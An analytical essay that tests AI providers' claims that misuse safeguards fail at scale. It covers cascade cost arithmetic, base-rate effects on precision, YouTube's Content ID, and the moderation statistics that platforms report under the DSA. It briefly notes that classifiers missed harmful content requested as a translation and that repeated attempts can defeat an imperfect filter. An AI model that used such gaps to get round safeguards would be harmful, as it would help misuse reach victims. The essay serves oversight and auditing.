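# Testing AI Providers' Claims That Safeguards Cannot Work at Their Volume

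## What a claim about volume says, and the arithmetic needed to test it

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rely on several kinds of safeguard against misuse. Output screening automatically checks a model's answers before or while the user receives them. Customer vetting, often called "know your customer" or KYC, means finding out who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend, before giving them access. Abuse monitoring means looking for misuse of a service and acting on it. A volume claim is the argument, sometimes made by providers and their trade bodies, that such a safeguard cannot work for them because they have too much traffic or too many customers.

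A claim that safeguards cannot work at a provider's volume depends mostly on four quantities: how many items there are to check, what one check costs, how often the check is wrong, and how common the offence is. Outsiders find such claims hard to answer because the provider holds the traffic data and the totals sound overwhelming, but they can often estimate these quantities without the provider's help.

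### Claims on record

The clearest example comes from Anthropic. In December 2024 the company introduced Clio, a tool that lets its staff study how people use its Claude models without reading individual chats. In the announcement, *Clio*, Anthropic wrote that "the sheer scale and diversity of what language models can do" made it "very difficult" to understand how people use them, let alone to monitor them comprehensively for safety.

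Google made a looser version of the argument on 30 May 2024, after its AI Overviews, machine-written summaries at the top of search results, embarrassed it with advice such as using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google (2024) wrote that with billions of queries a day "there are bound to be some oddities and errors". In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published estimates of how many conversations show signs of a mental health emergency, which it called "difficult to detect and measure given how rare they are". This claim is about rarity, which people easily confuse with volume.

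None of these statements amounts to a claim that a safeguard is unworkable, and AI developers seldom make the point even as directly as Anthropic did. Trade bodies sometimes speak for them. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to a proposed rule on identifying cloud customers. Others in the industry are milder. David Sullivan, head of the industry body Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025) that the work of keeping unwanted content and behaviour off online services will always be imperfect "but hopefully improving".

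A company that defends releasing a model by pointing to its filters will have trouble arguing that filters fail at volume, so developers have a reason to be careful about making that claim. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of four developers' safety documents, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all accept that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and all point to safeguards against misuse in response.

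A related argument concerns speed rather than volume. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Counting messages or customers would not confirm or refute that.

### Four things "we are too big" can mean

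A provider that cites volume may mean that the check cannot be run at all. One example of such a check running on comparable traffic is enough to refute this claim for that kind of check. OpenAI (2025) states that its classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless", assess text, images and audio in real time. So automatic screening can keep pace with a very large chatbot, however accurate it is. Some obstacles remain, but they often have little to do with size. For example, Anthropic excludes certain customers from Clio's analysis, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data, and such contracts would restrict a small company equally.

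The provider may instead mean that the check costs too much. To test this, an outsider needs to know the cost of checking one item or customer, the amount of traffic, and roughly what the provider earns and spends on that traffic.

A provider may instead claim that the check would miss too many offences or accuse too many innocent people. Cost figures can't test that claim, so a reviewer needs error rates measured on traffic that resembles real traffic, and an estimate of how common the offence is.

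The last possibility is privacy, which has the weakest connection with volume. If it is wrong for a company's staff to read a private conversation, it is wrong even on a service with a hundred users. An outsider needs to know who or what reads the material, how much of it, how long anyone keeps it, and what happens to people whose conversations turn out to be harmless. Anthropic listed privacy as an obstacle separate from scale and concluded that safety and privacy "aren't mutually exclusive".

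These readings are easy to confuse, and a discussion can move from one to the next as each is answered. If someone shows that a check is cheap, the provider may reply that it makes mistakes, and if it turns out to be accurate, that it intrudes on users' privacy. Each reply may be right, but a provider that has moved from cost to privacy has given up its claim about cost, and that is worth recording.

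### What a check costs

Hardly anyone proposes that people should read everything. Large services use a cascade, a sequence of checks in which a cheap one sees every item and passes only the suspicious ones to dearer ones. With three stages the cost is:

total cost = N × (c1 + e × c2 + h × c3)

N is the number of items, and c1, c2 and c3 are the costs per item of the cheap check, the more expensive check and human review. The share of all N items that reaches the more expensive check is e, and the share of all N items that reaches human review is h. A stage's escalation rate is the share of the items it receives that it passes to the next stage. This rate is e for the first stage and h divided by e for the second, because the second stage receives only a share e of the items.

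A hypothetical service handles 100 million messages a day. A small classifier checks every message at a thousandth of a cent each, for $1,000 a day. It escalates 1% of them to a larger model at a tenth of a cent each, for another $1,000. One in 10,000 of all messages goes to a human reviewer at $1 each, which adds $10,000. The three stages together cost $12,000 a day, or 0.012 cents per message. Having people read every message would cost $100 million a day, but nobody would build that system, so that figure is not the price of the safeguard.

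In the example, human reviewers see only 0.01% of the messages but account for five-sixths of the total cost. A provider that wants to cut its costs should therefore look first at h, and an outsider who doubts a provider's estimate should ask about h first.

If traffic grows tenfold, the bill rises to $120,000 a day, but the cost per message stays at 0.012 cents because N is outside the brackets. Costs that do not depend on traffic, such as building and testing the classifier, are lower per message for a large provider because it spreads them over more messages.

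Some people think costs rise much faster than this. Talking Points Memo's *The Economics That Define Social Media* argues that a platform's expenses grow arithmetically if it only supplies bandwidth and software, but become "exponential" if it tries to control how people use them. For that to be true of a cascade, something inside the brackets has to rise with N. A bigger service may attract more determined abusers, or spread into languages where the cheap check performs badly and escalates more, and here the "diversity" in Anthropic's statement matters more than the "scale". Skilled reviewers may also become scarce and expensive. Some safeguards also compare items with one another. If a provider looked for coordinated accounts by comparing every account with every other, twice as many accounts would mean four times as many comparisons. There are cheaper methods, such as grouping similar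 conversations, which is how Anthropic found a network of automated spam accounts in September 2024 even though no single conversation broke its rules. A provider that relies on any of these effects should be able to show e, h or a unit cost rising over time.

Revenue usually grows with N too. SpaceX, which owns the social network X and the Grok chatbot, warned investors in its *S-1/A*, a 2026 share filing, that losing users of X could reduce its subscription or advertising revenue. Gaining users can likewise increase that revenue. Real Life, a magazine about technology, has described growth in users and their activity as the business plan of every major social media company. To that extent, the company sought its volume and planned to earn money from it. The link is looser for chatbots with many free users, whose messages cost money and bring in little. Published accounts help show how much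 money a company has available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's filing as showing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026.

The overhead, which is the cost of a safeguard as a percentage of the cost of running the model it protects, is a more useful figure than the total bill. If the invented service spends half a cent generating each answer, its cascade has an overhead of 2.4% at any volume. A provider with enough volume could describe that same overhead as $44 million a year.

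### Why rare offences produce mostly false alarms

An inexpensive check may still perform badly, and four measures help show how badly. Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all items that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of items that don't break the rule but that the check flags anyway. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule.

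Anthropic's announcement of Clio gives examples of both missed violations and false alarms. The company's classifiers sometimes failed to flag violating content when a user asked Claude to translate it, which lowers recall. They also flagged job seekers asking for advice on their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics, which raises the false-positive rate.

Recall and the false-positive rate describe the check. Precision depends on prevalence as well, and this is what catches people out. Tarleton Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, mentions a detector of nude images with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the best of its kind at the time. Suppose that a detector with those rates checked a million messages. How much its flags are worth depends on what it is looking for:

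| Prevalence | Rule-breaking messages | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 94,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,400 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 94 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The bottom row uses OpenAI's estimate that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages indicate possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the detector flags 94 of the 100 relevant messages but also almost 50,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 530 is right. The detector is the same in every row, but here there are so many more harmless messages that the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber the correct flags. To make half of its flags correct at this prevalence, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,600.

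This base-rate effect is a serious problem for anyone who screens for rare offences, at any volume, because N does not appear in the calculation of precision. A service with the same detector and a thousand times the traffic would get a thousand times as many true and false flags, and one flag in 530 would still be correct.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower model reviews the flagged messages, confirming 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers would then see about 585 messages in every million, of which 85 would be real cases and 500 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.2% to about 14%, but recall would drop from 94% to about 85%, since each stage misses some real cases. This calculation is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the two checks err independently. The second check may well misclassify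 the same messages as the first.

When an offence is rare, nearly everything the first check escalates is a false alarm, so e in the cost formula is almost equal to the false-positive rate (5.009% against 5% in the example). Halving that rate therefore nearly halves the cost of the second stage. False positives also affect privacy. Human reviewers read h × N items, which is 585 in the example, and 500 of those come from people who did nothing to warrant review.

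The first step is to decide what counts as an item. OpenAI estimated that psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the people active in a given week, so the problem is seven times as common when counted by person. The choice also affects recall. In 2026 OpenAI described signs of risk as sometimes subtle, spread across several messages or buried in ordinary conversation. A check that reads one message at a time will miss such signs, however accurate it is on single messages.

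### The strongest case for the providers

The best-known argument that volume defeats moderation is *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, which Mike Masnick published in 2019 on his technology policy blog Techdirt. It argues that content moderation at scale "is impossible to do well" for three reasons. First, anyone whose post a platform removes will probably disagree with the removal. Second, moderation depends on judgment and context, so reasonable people reach different answers. When Masnick and his colleagues gave eight cases to a conference of moderation specialists, the specialists did not all agree on any of them. Third, even a low error rate produces many mistakes at high volume. A platform that gets 99.9% of its decisions right makes 1,000 mistakes in a million. Facebook's users were reportedly uploading 350 million photos a day, which at the same accuracy means 350,000 mistakes a day,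 and a journalist can easily find some of them.

Gillespie, a communication scholar at Microsoft Research and Cornell University, focuses more on how size changes the work. In his 2018 essay he calls it "practically impossible" for moderators to examine every contribution before it appears, so platforms publish first and filter afterwards. In 2009 Facebook could still moderate with 150 of its 850 employees. Later the large platforms came to depend on contract workers, who may have seconds for each complaint and often see the post without its context. Gillespie argues that moderation at this scale is a different activity from what a small forum does, and that methods that suit the forum do not carry over.

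Gillespie does not conclude that machines should take over. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), he writes that people often justify automated moderation as a necessary response to the size of the platforms, but that even if automation worked, it is not clear that we should adopt it. The earlier essay gives part of the reason. Mistaking the occasional baby photo for pornography is a nuisance, whereas treating black skin differently from white skin is unjust, yet the average error rate can be the same in both cases. He was more impatient by the time of *The Fact of Content Moderation* (Gillespie, 2023), where he told researchers that they need not solve the industry's problems on the industry's terms. He is an awkward ally for a provider because he accepts that size rules out some methods but distrusts the use of size as an argument.

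The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group with no commercial interest in the matter, also expects companies to fail at moderating at scale, at least if they care about protecting expression.

Masnick and Gillespie were writing about social media, and some of their arguments apply to AI models better than others. A chatbot's provider generates the answer itself, so it can check the answer before anyone sees it instead of publishing first and filtering later. But social platforms detect much of their harmful content through reports from users who are offended by it. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a fraud will not report the answer, and the victim never sees the conversation, so AI providers have to find much of this misuse themselves.

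### Many errors, low error rates

Only the last of Masnick's three grounds depends on volume. People resent removals even on a forum of fifty members, and the specialists at his conference failed to agree on eight cases. Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, made a similar distinction when he spoke to Frazier and colleagues. His team could reduce hate speech and bullying to fairly low levels once the company had defined them. It could not do the same for harm that fell outside every definition, and he did not think more money would solve that. A volume claim is therefore weakest where a rule is precise, and a provider that finds a rule too vague to apply should say so instead of citing its traffic.

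Making 350,000 mistakes in 350 million decisions is an error rate of one in a thousand. At the same rate, a site that handles 1,000 photos a day averages one mistake a day. A person who uploads a photo runs the same risk on either site. The larger site makes more mistakes and more correct decisions in the same proportion, and both sites face the question of whether one mistake in a thousand is good enough.

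A filter can be "99.9% accurate" and still be useless if violations are rare. If one message in 10,000 breaks a rule, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. Readers can't judge whether a safeguard works from a figure like Masnick's unless recall and the false-positive rate are stated separately.

Counts still matter because they measure the harm done and the work needed to address it. Gillespie quotes Del Harvey, then head of trust and safety at Twitter, who explained in 2014 that if 99.999% of tweets posed no risk, the rest would come to about 150,000 a month. She offered this figure as a measure of the challenge, but it can also be used to estimate staffing. At five minutes each, reviewing 150,000 tweets takes 12,500 hours, or about 83 people working 150 hours a month. This leaves out the hard part, which is finding those tweets among 15 billion, but a company can budget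 for a review staff of that size.

Companies can also use low rates to make a problem look small. Google reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview, or at most about 143 in a billion. That rate is impressive, but it covers harmful or obscene content, not wrong answers. The Decoder, a news site about AI, objected that Google can always dismiss criticism as a few outliers among billions of searches. Outsiders who try to measure the rate themselves may end up arguing about the method. When a later study tested the accuracy of AI Overviews, Google replied that the study had used one AI to grade another on an error-ridden benchmark, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users sounds negligible, but Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that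 it amounts to 560,000 people. An outsider should ask for both the rate and the count, and be wary of a provider that cites a large count to explain why it cannot act but a tiny rate to explain why it doesn't need to.

An imperfect safeguard can still be useful. Masnick wrote that his theorem is no reason to do nothing, and that companies can do better. The alternative to a filter that catches 85% of violations is often one that catches none, so the filter's value depends on how the harm it prevents compares with the trouble its false alarms cause. Low precision may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second look or displays a helpline number, but not if it closes an account or brings in the police.

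An imperfect filter comes close to useless in one situation, when an abuser can keep trying. If a filter stops 90% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider closes the account at the first flag, the chance falls to 10% per account, and the abuser's overall chance of success then depends on how easily they can open another one. That overall chance depends on how screening, monitoring and vetting work together, and it is the same whether the provider has a thousand customers or a billion.

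## YouTube's Content ID: checking every upload for copyright

In March 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube and its owner, Google, for $1 billion over clips of Viacom programmes that users had uploaded without permission. English football's Premier League and others brought a similar suit in May. The volume of uploads later helped YouTube in court, but in 2007 the company had already launched Content ID, a system that compares every upload with a library of copyrighted works.

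### How volume came into the court case

The case depended on a "safe harbor" in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law. The safe harbor shields websites from paying damages for what their users upload, but only if they remove infringing material when a copyright owner reports it or when they learn of it in some other way. The two sides disagreed about what counts as learning of infringing material.

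Viacom and the other plaintiffs argued that YouTube was well aware of the infringement on its site. Credit Suisse, Google's financial adviser, had reportedly estimated that more than 60% of YouTube's content was "premium" copyrighted material and that only a tenth of this was authorised. In *Viacom Int'l, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that such estimates were not enough to remove YouTube's legal protection. A site loses that protection only if it knows of particular infringing clips, or of facts that make them obvious, because it cannot remove a clip that it has not identified. The law also does not require a site to monitor its users to keep the protection. But the court added that a site may not deliberately avoid finding out about infringement, and it sent the case back because the founders' emails suggested that they had known about specific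 clips.

In 2013 the trial judge, Louis Stanton, ruled for YouTube again. By March 2010 users were uploading more than 24 hours of video every minute, and Courthouse News quotes Stanton's conclusion that "no service provider could possibly be aware" of what each video contained. Viacom admitted in its brief, quoted in the ruling (Southern District of New York, 2013), that YouTube's inability to say which clips it had known about was "hardly surprising given the volume of material at issue".

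The volume of uploads therefore explained why YouTube had not known about particular clips. The law did not require YouTube to check them, so the court did not have to decide whether it could have. A rough calculation suggests that people could conceivably have watched every upload in 2010. Users were uploading 24 hours of video a minute, or 34,560 hours a day, which 4,320 people could have watched in eight-hour shifts. At the more recent rate of 500 hours a minute, it would take 90,000 people. In either case, viewers could not have told from watching a clip whether the copyright owner had licensed it.

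YouTube had commercial and legal reasons to check uploads anyway. In March 2006, co-founder Jawed Karim wrote that the company had no legal duty to monitor content but would benefit from removing "blatantly illegal" material before anyone complained. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) attributes Content ID to growing legal pressure from large rights holders. Content ID had been running for more than five years when Stanton wrote that nobody could be aware of every video's contents.

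### How the matching works

A rights holder, such as a film studio or record label, first gives YouTube a copy of the work, called a reference file, with details of who owns the work and in which countries. YouTube then uses the file to compute a fingerprint, a compact numerical description of how the work sounds or looks. A good fingerprint changes little when somebody compresses or slightly alters the file.

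YouTube scans each uploaded video for matches with the reference files, which already numbered more than 80 million in 2018. For music, the system first looks for the same recording. If it doesn't find it, it compares melodies, so it can also recognise cover versions. One video can match several works, and several owners can claim it.

When Content ID finds a match, it normally applies an instruction that the rights holder chose in advance. The rights holder can block the video, or leave it up and either track its views or collect its advertising revenue. The instruction can vary by country and by how much of the work appears in the video.

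When a match is uncertain, Content ID puts the possible claim in a queue for manual review. YouTube expects rights holders to have expert staff for this work, which is one reason it gives fewer than 8,000 of them access to the system. Content ID is in effect a cascade in which rights holders pay for much of the human review, usually the most expensive stage.

Some users try to escape detection by mirroring the video, putting a frame around it or shifting the pitch of the audio. YouTube can make the matching more tolerant of such changes, but if it is too tolerant, the system will claim works that are merely similar. Short or poor-quality extracts are also harder to recognise. Arnórsson and colleagues infer from tests by Google engineers in 2007 that a similar algorithm can detect 99.7% of full music tracks, but only about 90% of degraded ten-second snippets.

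### What it cost and what it earned

*How Google Fights Piracy* (Google, 2018) puts the company's investment in Content ID at more than $100 million, including staff and computing. YouTube has since given a figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" for all its copyright tools, including the web form anyone can use to request a removal. Neither figure is annual, and neither separates computing costs from staff costs.

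An outsider can still roughly estimate the cost of checking an hour of video. Users were uploading 400 hours of video a minute in 2018, or about 210 million hours a year. If Google had spent the whole $100 million in that one year, each hour would have cost about 48 cents to check. But it spent the money over roughly eleven years, so the average was probably much lower.

By 2018 YouTube had paid rights holders more than $3 billion from videos claimed through Content ID, and by the end of 2024 the total exceeded $12 billion. These payments help explain why the system lasted, although they are not YouTube's profit. Rights holders choose to earn money from more than 90% of claims, so most matched videos stay online and can carry advertising.

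### Two and a half billion claims

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that rights holders made 2,502,941,368 claims through Content ID in 2025, the year covered by YouTube's newest copyright transparency report. That was 14% more than in 2024. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* puts manual claims for 2024 at about 6.9 million, which means that the system made about 99.7% of that year's claims automatically.

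Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the rights holder had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

The rights holder who made the claim is the first to judge a dispute, so an uploader "wins" if the rights holder withdraws the claim or fails to answer within 30 days. Arnórsson and colleagues mention a small study of 29 claims in which rights holders withdrew eight and let the other 21 expire. Some of the 67% may therefore be valid claims that rights holders didn't defend.

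Disputes also take work, mostly for rights holders. If each took five minutes to review, the 2025 disputes would have required almost 600 full-time reviewers. An AI provider that offered its users a similar process would probably have to employ the reviewers itself.

### Why few disputes do not mean few errors

The dispute rate counts only the people who objected. Many people with good grounds may not object, and videos that are never uploaded cannot be disputed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called it "laughable" to infer from the small number of disputes that Content ID works. In a separate white paper, EFF argued that video makers fear the law and large media companies, and depend too heavily on YouTube to challenge the system. *We Learn Through Mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) reports that most of the creators interviewed censored themselves, avoided certain material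 or adjusted their work before posting it, partly because they feared penalties and could not make use of appeals.

Other uploaders have little reason to contest a Content ID claim. A claim usually affects the video but not the account, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, and an uploader who was not earning money from a video may lose nothing when a record label starts to earn money from it. Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through the web form in 2025, almost twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. The web form attracts more abuse, which explains some of the difference, but uploaders also lose more from a removal than from a claim.

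Even a small error rate among undisputed claims could mean more errors than the disputes revealed. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025. If just 2% of undisputed claims were also wrong, that would add almost 50 million errors.

To measure Content ID's errors directly, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 15,740 private videos with a blank picture and music whose copyright status they had already established. In a preliminary draft, they report that Content ID flagged 55% of 4,000 extracts from protected commercial recordings and named the right work in 97.9% of the flagged cases. It flagged about 90% of recordings from major labels and roughly 50% of those from other labels, which suggests that many of the misses came from absent reference files or from rights holders who had chosen not to enforce their rights.

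The researchers also uploaded 790 recordings of old classical music that nobody should have been able to claim under YouTube's own rules. Content ID flagged 45% of them, usually because it recognised the composition but matched the upload to somebody else's recording. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so 45% is not the false-positive rate for ordinary uploads. The result does show that a system can be good at matching and still make many wrong claims.

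Bad reference files cause some errors that do grow with the size of the system. One news channel supplied a reference file containing public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then claimed other channels' videos of the same footage, including NASA's own. YouTube acknowledges that one bad file can affect thousands of videos.

Dispute figures also leave out anything the system missed, because users can only dispute claims that were made. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* described unauthorised uploads with more than 250 million views in total, including a newly released Disney film. A YouTube spokesperson answered that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in a year, but that figure doesn't show what share of unauthorised uploads the system missed.

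### Matching a known file and judging a new sentence

Content ID disproves the claim that a company cannot automatically check everything it receives at YouTube's volume. Uploads grew from 24 hours of video a minute in 2010 to more than 500, and YouTube kept checking them. It paid for this because it faced expensive lawsuits and the matches earned money. A provider with neither incentive might find the same safeguard poor value, but that would reflect its priorities rather than its volume.

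The comparison with AI models is weaker on accuracy. Content ID checks whether part of a video matches a file that a rights holder has supplied, and that question usually has a definite answer. A check on a chatbot's answers often has nothing to match against, because the model has just written the text. The same explanation of how a poison works may help a nurse or a murderer, and the evidence of which one is asking may be in an earlier message or outside the conversation.

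Copyright law allows some unlicensed uses, such as quoting a film in a review. A fingerprint match cannot show whether a use qualifies or whether the uploader has a licence. Where it can, YouTube leaves those questions to the two parties and, if necessary, the courts. Content ID's cheap, automatic matching is therefore good evidence about AI safeguards that look for known material, such as copies of song lyrics or images already on a list of child-abuse material. For safeguards that have to interpret new text, an auditor needs evidence from systems that do the same.

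### What does the provider already check?

An auditor can apply the main lesson of this case to any provider by asking what it already checks at full volume for its own reasons. Companies often have such checks. For example, Google's *Transparency Center* reports that the company blocked 8.3 billion bad advertisements in 2025. An AI provider that charges by use has to measure every paid request, and one that limits request rates has to count requests as they arrive.

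These checks differ in how much they reveal about the safeguard that the provider says it cannot run:

| Existing check | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | The provider can measure each request and link it to an account | Whether it can assess the content |
| Rate limits | It can refuse a request immediately | Whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones |
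| Matching known child-abuse images | It can compare content with a list | Whether it can recognise new material |
| Spam detection | It can look for suspicious patterns and act on them | How accurate it would be for a different offence |

The auditor should then ask about the existing check that most resembles the disputed safeguard: what it costs per item, how many items go to human reviewers, who pays those reviewers, and how the provider measures errors. If the provider cites a low rate of complaints or appeals, the auditor should ask for a test on items whose correct classification is already known.

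## What Meta, TikTok and YouTube report about staff, spending and mistakes

Unlike Content ID, the systems that moderate Facebook and TikTok have to interpret posts that nobody has seen before. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires Facebook, TikTok and other online platforms with more than 45 million EU users to publish reports on their moderation at least every six months. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, also expects details of their moderation teams, including the languages they speak.

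Each company used to choose the format of its transparency reports, which made them hard to compare. A common template has applied since July 2025, and the first reports to use it cover the second half of that year. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses these reports for eight large platforms, including TikTok, YouTube, and Meta's Facebook and Instagram.

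### The reported figures

In the table below, the numbers of actions and the accuracy measures come from Trujillo and colleagues. YouTube's figures for automated share, staffing and appeals come from Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), and TikTok's figures for automated share and staffing come from the trade publication Social Media Today. Meta's headcount comes from Drecksler (2026), who writes about e-commerce. The number of videos TikTok restored comes from Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, and the share of appeals that succeeded across all platforms comes from the European Commission.

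| | Facebook | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the EU on the platform's own initiative, second half of 2025 | 171.8 million | 55.9 million | 258.7 million | 30.0 million, plus 48.3 million against ads |
| Automated share | No decision marked as fully automated in the EU's database | Same as Facebook | 94.1% of removals, first half of 2026 | 98.8% of detections, first half of 2025 |
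| Precision of automated tools, second half of 2025 | 96% | 97% | 97.6% | 86.4% |
| Recall of automated tools, second half of 2025 | 52% | 73% | 93.8% | 0.15% |
| Human moderators | About 5,900 for the EU, August 2026 | Shared with Facebook | 3,738 for the EU, first half of 2026 | More than 8,600 worldwide, June 2025 |
| Decisions reversed | Part of the EU-wide figure of 30% of appeals | Same as Facebook | 8.4 million videos restored worldwide, last quarter of 2025 (4.8% of removals) | 56% of the complaints it decided, first half of 2025 |

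Few of these rows allow a fair comparison. An "action" can mean removing a post, hiding it from some users or stopping it from earning money. Totals also depend on what a company counts. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports 112 million for the second half, but by then TikTok had begun to include comments.

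The companies' automation figures cover different stages of moderation. YouTube's 98.8% is the share of actions that began with automated detection, though a person may have made the final decision. TikTok's 94.1% is the share of removals that no person reviewed. Meta reports extensive automation in its own documents but marked none of its entries in the EU's database as fully automated. The staff figures cover the EU for Meta and TikTok but the whole world for YouTube.

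Precision and recall look easier to compare, but the companies seem to have measured them on very different material. An outsider can work this out because the platforms also report accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. If p is the share of rule-breaking items in the material a company tested, then:

1 − accuracy = p × (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The left side is the share of wrong decisions. On the right, "1 − recall" accounts for the violations the tool missed, and the rest for its false alarms. TikTok reported an accuracy of 91.8%, so p comes to about 96%. Yet TikTok removes only about 0.5% of uploaded videos. It probably tested its tools on posts that its systems or users had already flagged, so the 93.8% recall is weak evidence of how well the tools catch violations that nobody noticed.

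Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, which is possible only if no more than about 1% of its test material broke the rules. That share is much closer to ordinary traffic, so Facebook's recall of 52%, though far lower than TikTok's, is probably more realistic.

YouTube's numbers imply that about 1.1% of its material broke the rules and its tools caught almost none of it. But Google says automated systems first detect the vast majority of the content it acts on, so YouTube may have counted only what its tools removed without human help. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same material, whatever the value of p. These calculations assume that each company measured accuracy, precision and recall on a single set of items, and an auditor should ask what that set was.

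### Estimating what the filters miss

YouTube estimates how much harmful material users still see, which removal counts don't measure. It takes a random sample of views, sends the videos to human reviewers, and calculates what share of the views went to videos that broke its rules. Because the sample comes from all views, it can include violations that no filter flagged and no user reported. Google put this "violative view rate" at 0.10–0.12% in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14–0.15% in the second, or roughly 10 to 15 views in every 10,000.

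Meta publishes similar prevalence estimates for many of its rules. For example, its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

Sampling is a good answer to the claim that a service is too big to measure. The sample needed for a given margin of error hardly grows with traffic, so a large provider spends about as much on its estimate as a small one.

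Low prevalence may mean that few people are breaking the rules, so it does not prove that the filters work. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed, can be estimated from one sample of removed posts and another of posts left up. Suppose a platform removes 5,000 of a million posts, and reviewers estimate from a sample that 4,500 of them broke the rules. If 0.2% of a random sample of the other 995,000 also break the rules, the platform missed about 1,990. Its recall is then 4,500 out of 6,490, or 69%. The samples have to be drawn from posts rather than views, because a sample of views gives popular posts more weight.

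Prevalence estimates can also change when users' behaviour does not. A stricter policy on gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. On Instagram, the estimate for adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

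In the same report, Meta announced that AI would help measure prevalence. The estimate for nudity on Facebook then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that it deployed to catch more of this content, and it may be right. But if similar models both remove posts and label the sample, they may overlook the same violations, and the estimate could fall while users see just as much nudity. An auditor should ask Meta to have people label part of the sample without seeing the models' answers.

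### Why a high "proactive rate" proves little

Platforms often publish a more flattering number, the proactive rate. TikTok's was 99.1% worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Social Media Today reported that TikTok gave a similar figure, 96.3%, in its first report under an EU code of conduct on hate speech.

The page on hateful conduct in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines the proactive rate as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before people reported it. This calculation leaves out every post that neither the company nor its users found, so TikTok's 99% figure does not show that it catches 99% of violations.

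Suppose that users post 1,000 pieces of hate speech. The platform finds 95 of them, users report another five, and the platform removes all 100. Its proactive rate is 95%, but its recall is only 10%. If users then stop reporting posts, the platform removes just the 95 it finds itself, and its proactive rate rises to 100%.

The proactive rate would be even less useful for a chatbot, because people who misuse one don't report their own conversations. A provider that found a single case of misuse in a year could truthfully report a rate of 100%.

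### What appeals leave out

Since the DSA took effect, users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. As with disputes over Content ID, this share is not an error rate for all decisions, because people who appeal are probably more likely than others to have a good case.

Google Shopping's figures for the first half of 2025 show how appeals can make an error rate look too high or too low. Merchants and other account owners in the EU appealed fewer than 0.07% of its automated actions. Google reversed its decision in 71% of the appeals it closed, which came to fewer than 0.05% of all the actions. A critic could cite the first figure as the error rate and Google could cite the second, but measuring the real rate would require checking a random sample of all the actions, including those nobody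 appealed.

YouTube reversed its decision in 56% of the complaints it resolved in the same period. Most of these reversals concerned limits on earning money from videos, and such limits made up only about 0.5% of YouTube's actions. The 56% is therefore a poor measure of how often YouTube wrongly removes videos for hate speech.

TikTok's published accuracy figure may leave out some errors. The company reports 97.6% precision for automated removals in the EU, which implies that 2.4% of them are wrong. Worldwide, the number of videos it restored in the last quarter of 2025 was 4.8% of the number it removed. The two figures cover different places and kinds of content, but the gap is a reason to ask TikTok how it chose the removals it checked.

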